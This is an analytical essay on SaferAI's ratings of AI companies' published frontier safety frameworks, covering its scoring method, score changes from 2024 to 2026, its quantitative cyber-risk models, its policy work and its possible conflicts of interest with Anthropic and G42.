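SaferAI now rates companies only on their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares each framework with 65 criteria, grouped under identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the practice and 50% if it covers the practice moderately but leaves important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

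SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic scores 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance, which average to 34%. Its governance score is the highest of any company, and it is the only one to document a role similar to an executive risk officer. Its analysis score is low partly because no company scores even 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Companies tend to promise to avoid "severe" risks without saying how to measure them.

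One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency. The scoring still involves a lot of judgement, such as whether a vague passage "partially" or "moderately" meets a criterion. But SaferAI publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or reader who disagrees with a score can find exactly where.

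### Scores since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, covering six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, endorsed them, according to Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The second edition, published on 17 July 2025, covered twelve companies, though press reports gave only five of the scores. The latest scores are in a paper that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in early 2026. These scores differ so little from the July ones that the paper is closer to a revised write-up of the second edition than to a third edition.

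| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | Not rated | Not reported | 24% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not reported | 18% |
| Amazon | Not rated | Not reported | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Not rated | Not reported | 16% |
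| Magic | Not rated | Not reported | 11% |
| Naver | Not rated | Not reported | 10% |
| Cohere | Not rated | Not reported | 8% |
| Mistral | "Very weak" | Not rated | Not rated |

Meta's 2024 score comes from TIME's report on the second edition. Google DeepMind's score is an estimate based on Semafor's statement that it was twice Meta's.

The 2024 scores are not directly comparable with the later ones. The first edition considered all public documents, including research papers, and did not score governance. SaferAI worried about counting governance twice, since good governance also improves everything else a company does (*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*).

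Anthropic's score fell from 44% to 35%, partly because of this change of method and partly because Anthropic changed its policy. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. Campos told TIME this was "very bad process".

xAI's and Meta's scores probably rose more because both companies had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 than because of the ratings. xAI scored zero in October 2024 because it had published almost nothing about risk management, so almost any framework would have raised its score. SaferAI's ratings may have added some pressure, but there is no direct evidence of it.

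### What the ratings leave out

A rating of published policies cannot show whether a company follows them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A rating also misses any strong safeguards that a company keeps private. A high score doesn't mean a policy is good either, because a company can earn one for clearly defining a danger threshold that is far too high.

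A Google DeepMind spokesperson made a similar objection in July 2025, telling TIME that the ratings did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts. Campos accepted that Google did some good safety research, but said its policies contained few solid commitments. Stelling and colleagues add that a research paper may describe something a company did only once, while a framework commits it to a continuing practice.

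Ratings of AI companies depend heavily on the evidence used. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, considers a broader range of evidence than SaferAI and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how its models could cause harm. SaferAI's scores are useful for comparing what companies have promised, but they are a poor guide to which company is safest.

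The ratings are also lenient toward some companies, because SaferAI doesn't score the six that promised frameworks in Seoul but never published them. One of these is Mistral, which was rated "very weak" in 2024 and now has no rating. Readers could easily miss that this is worse than a low score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader set of grades, ranks Mistral last.

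Anthropic's 34% is also out of date because it is the score for a May 2025 policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Searches found no score for the new version.

### The framework behind the ratings

SaferAI took its criteria from its own proposal for how AI companies should manage risk, which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues published in February 2025 as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The ratings therefore measure how close companies come to SaferAI's ideal. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 51%, though that is almost three times the median score of 18%.

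The framework starts with a risk tolerance, ideally a maximum probability of a given amount of harm per year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it, as they do in aviation, but want companies to publish their own until regulators do. The company then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and one for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get around them.

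When a model crosses a risk threshold, the company must meet the matching control threshold or stop development until it can. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Any two of these quantities determine the third. Suppose a model with that score would create a 5% yearly chance of such damage if it had no safeguards. Safeguards would have to remove at least four fifths of that risk to bring it down to 1%. If they could remove only half, the company would have to keep the model less capable or accept a risk of 2.5%. Campos and colleagues expect that companies will mostly have to limit capabilities, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

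A company could do most of this work before the final training run, when it is under less pressure to release a product. It could predict from earlier models which thresholds the new one would probably cross, and prepare the safeguards in time. During training it would mainly have to measure the indicators and look for risks it had missed.

The framework also makes named managers at the company responsible for particular risks. A chief risk officer challenges their decisions without making them, and the board and independent auditors check the whole process.

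The difficult part of the example above is the 5%, because a company needs a credible method for getting from a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard with current methods. Without such a method, the thresholds would look precise but be little better than the companies' existing ones. SaferAI's largest research project tries to develop one, starting with cyberattacks.

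### Estimating cyber risk

SaferAI's first step was *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a small study that linked one test to one part of a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The full method is in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

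For each scenario, they estimate the expected damage per year as:

*number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack*

In the model, an attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and succeeds only if the attacker completes all of them. The chance of success is the chance of completing the first step, multiplied by the chance of completing the second after the first, and so on.

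Small improvements can combine to cause a large increase in damage in such a model. Suppose 100 groups each launch 20 attacks a year, each attack must succeed at three steps with a 50% chance each, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. An attack then has a 12.5% chance of success, so the expected damage is $250 million a year. If AI raises the chance for one step to 80% and lets each group launch 30 attacks a year, the expected damage rises to $600 million.

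Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and expert review. They then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tests of a given difficulty. The tests came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A full set of answers had 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, and each estimate included a range of uncertainty. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again.

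This was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts for those, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to produce a range of possible damage for each scenario.

In the main result, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but the fall may be an artefact, because their ranges were narrower than the original estimates and left out some of the most expensive attacks, which lowered the average.

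Another reason for caution is that the simulated experts' estimates differed from human experts' in the one scenario that had both. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because it lets experts see where they disagree.

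The estimates for "current" AI date from October 2025 and are based on an AI that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI that could solve every task, and found much higher risks. Given how fast AI has improved since October 2025, the higher estimates are probably now the better guide.

These models are the SaferAI work that most plausibly resulted from a particular donation, since Gleave's grant helped pay for two machine-learning researchers. The models may also have helped SaferAI win its part in the EU contract, which calls for the same kind of work.

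### Contributions to rules and standards

SaferAI's role in policymaking is well documented, but its effect is not. Papadatos sat on an expert working group for the Code of Practice, Gealy holds posts in the European and international standards bodies, and SaferAI took part in an OECD taskforce on the Hiroshima Process, under which companies report how they follow a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. These positions gave SaferAI a chance to influence the texts, but searches found no clause in the Code, passage in a standard or question in the OECD's reporting form that anyone involved attributes to SaferAI.

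Similar wording would be weak evidence that SaferAI influenced the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but SaferAI and the Code's drafters could both have drawn on older risk management practice. Policy texts also influenced SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI designed its first ratings to be compatible with the AI Act and the Hiroshima Process, according to Chow, and in 2025 it rated companies against texts including the Code, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025).

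Campos's criticism of the Code is some evidence that SaferAI did not influence it much. The distinction between risk tolerance and risk indicators is central to SaferAI's framework, and he thinks the Code got it wrong. SaferAI may still have improved other parts, or stopped the text from being worse, but outsiders have no good way to check.

The standards are at an early stage. General ones for AI management and risk already exist, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, and Campos and colleagues suggest that companies could build on them. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, lists unsolved problems at each step of risk management. It is unclear whether CEN and CENELEC have finished the European risk management standard that Gealy co-leads. If the Commission cites it, companies that follow it would get a legal benefit, so it could become SaferAI's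 most important contribution.

SaferAI contributed to the safety framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. This is the clearest case of SaferAI helping to write a text.

### Tallinn, Anthropic and G42

Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so he could gain if a rating made the company look safer than its competitors. He has also been one of SaferAI's most important donors. In October 2024, Chow reported that SaferAI's main funders were Tallinn and Founders Pledge, which suggests that Tallinn's money made up a large part of SaferAI's early budget. Based on that report, Founders Pledge was probably a major donor too, though searches found no record of the grant from Founders Pledge itself and no figure for it.

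SFF's Recommenders evaluate the applicants, which partly separates Tallinn from SaferAI, but Tallinn decides how much weight each Recommender gets and can change the final amounts. SaferAI also knows where the money comes from, and an organisation can treat a donor's company leniently without anyone asking it to.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point in SaferAI's latest ratings, although OpenAI does better on both identification and analysis. Without governance, which SaferAI added in 2025, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. The addition does not seem intended to favor Anthropic. SaferAI had announced in 2024 that it wanted to add governance, which is a normal part of risk management in other industries, and Anthropic had also come first that year, when governance did not count.

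SaferAI also cut Anthropic's score in July 2025, rated its risk management "weak", and criticised the company in the press. That year, SFF recommended $311,000 for SaferAI, the most it has ever recommended in SaferAI's own name. This suggests that Tallinn was not trying to punish criticism of Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first in July 2025 and in its summer 2026 index, where the company leads in five of six areas. Tallinn co-founded the institute, so these rankings are weaker support than they seem. However, a panel of outside experts gave the 2025 grades and considered much more than safety frameworks.

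SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest with G42. It helped write G42's framework and then scored it, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The high score could just mean that SaferAI's advice was good by SaferAI's own standards. But Campos and colleagues want AI companies to have auditors who are independent of the people they check, and SaferAI was not independent of G42. It is unclear whether G42 paid for the help. Leaving G42 out would not change the order of the other companies or the median score.
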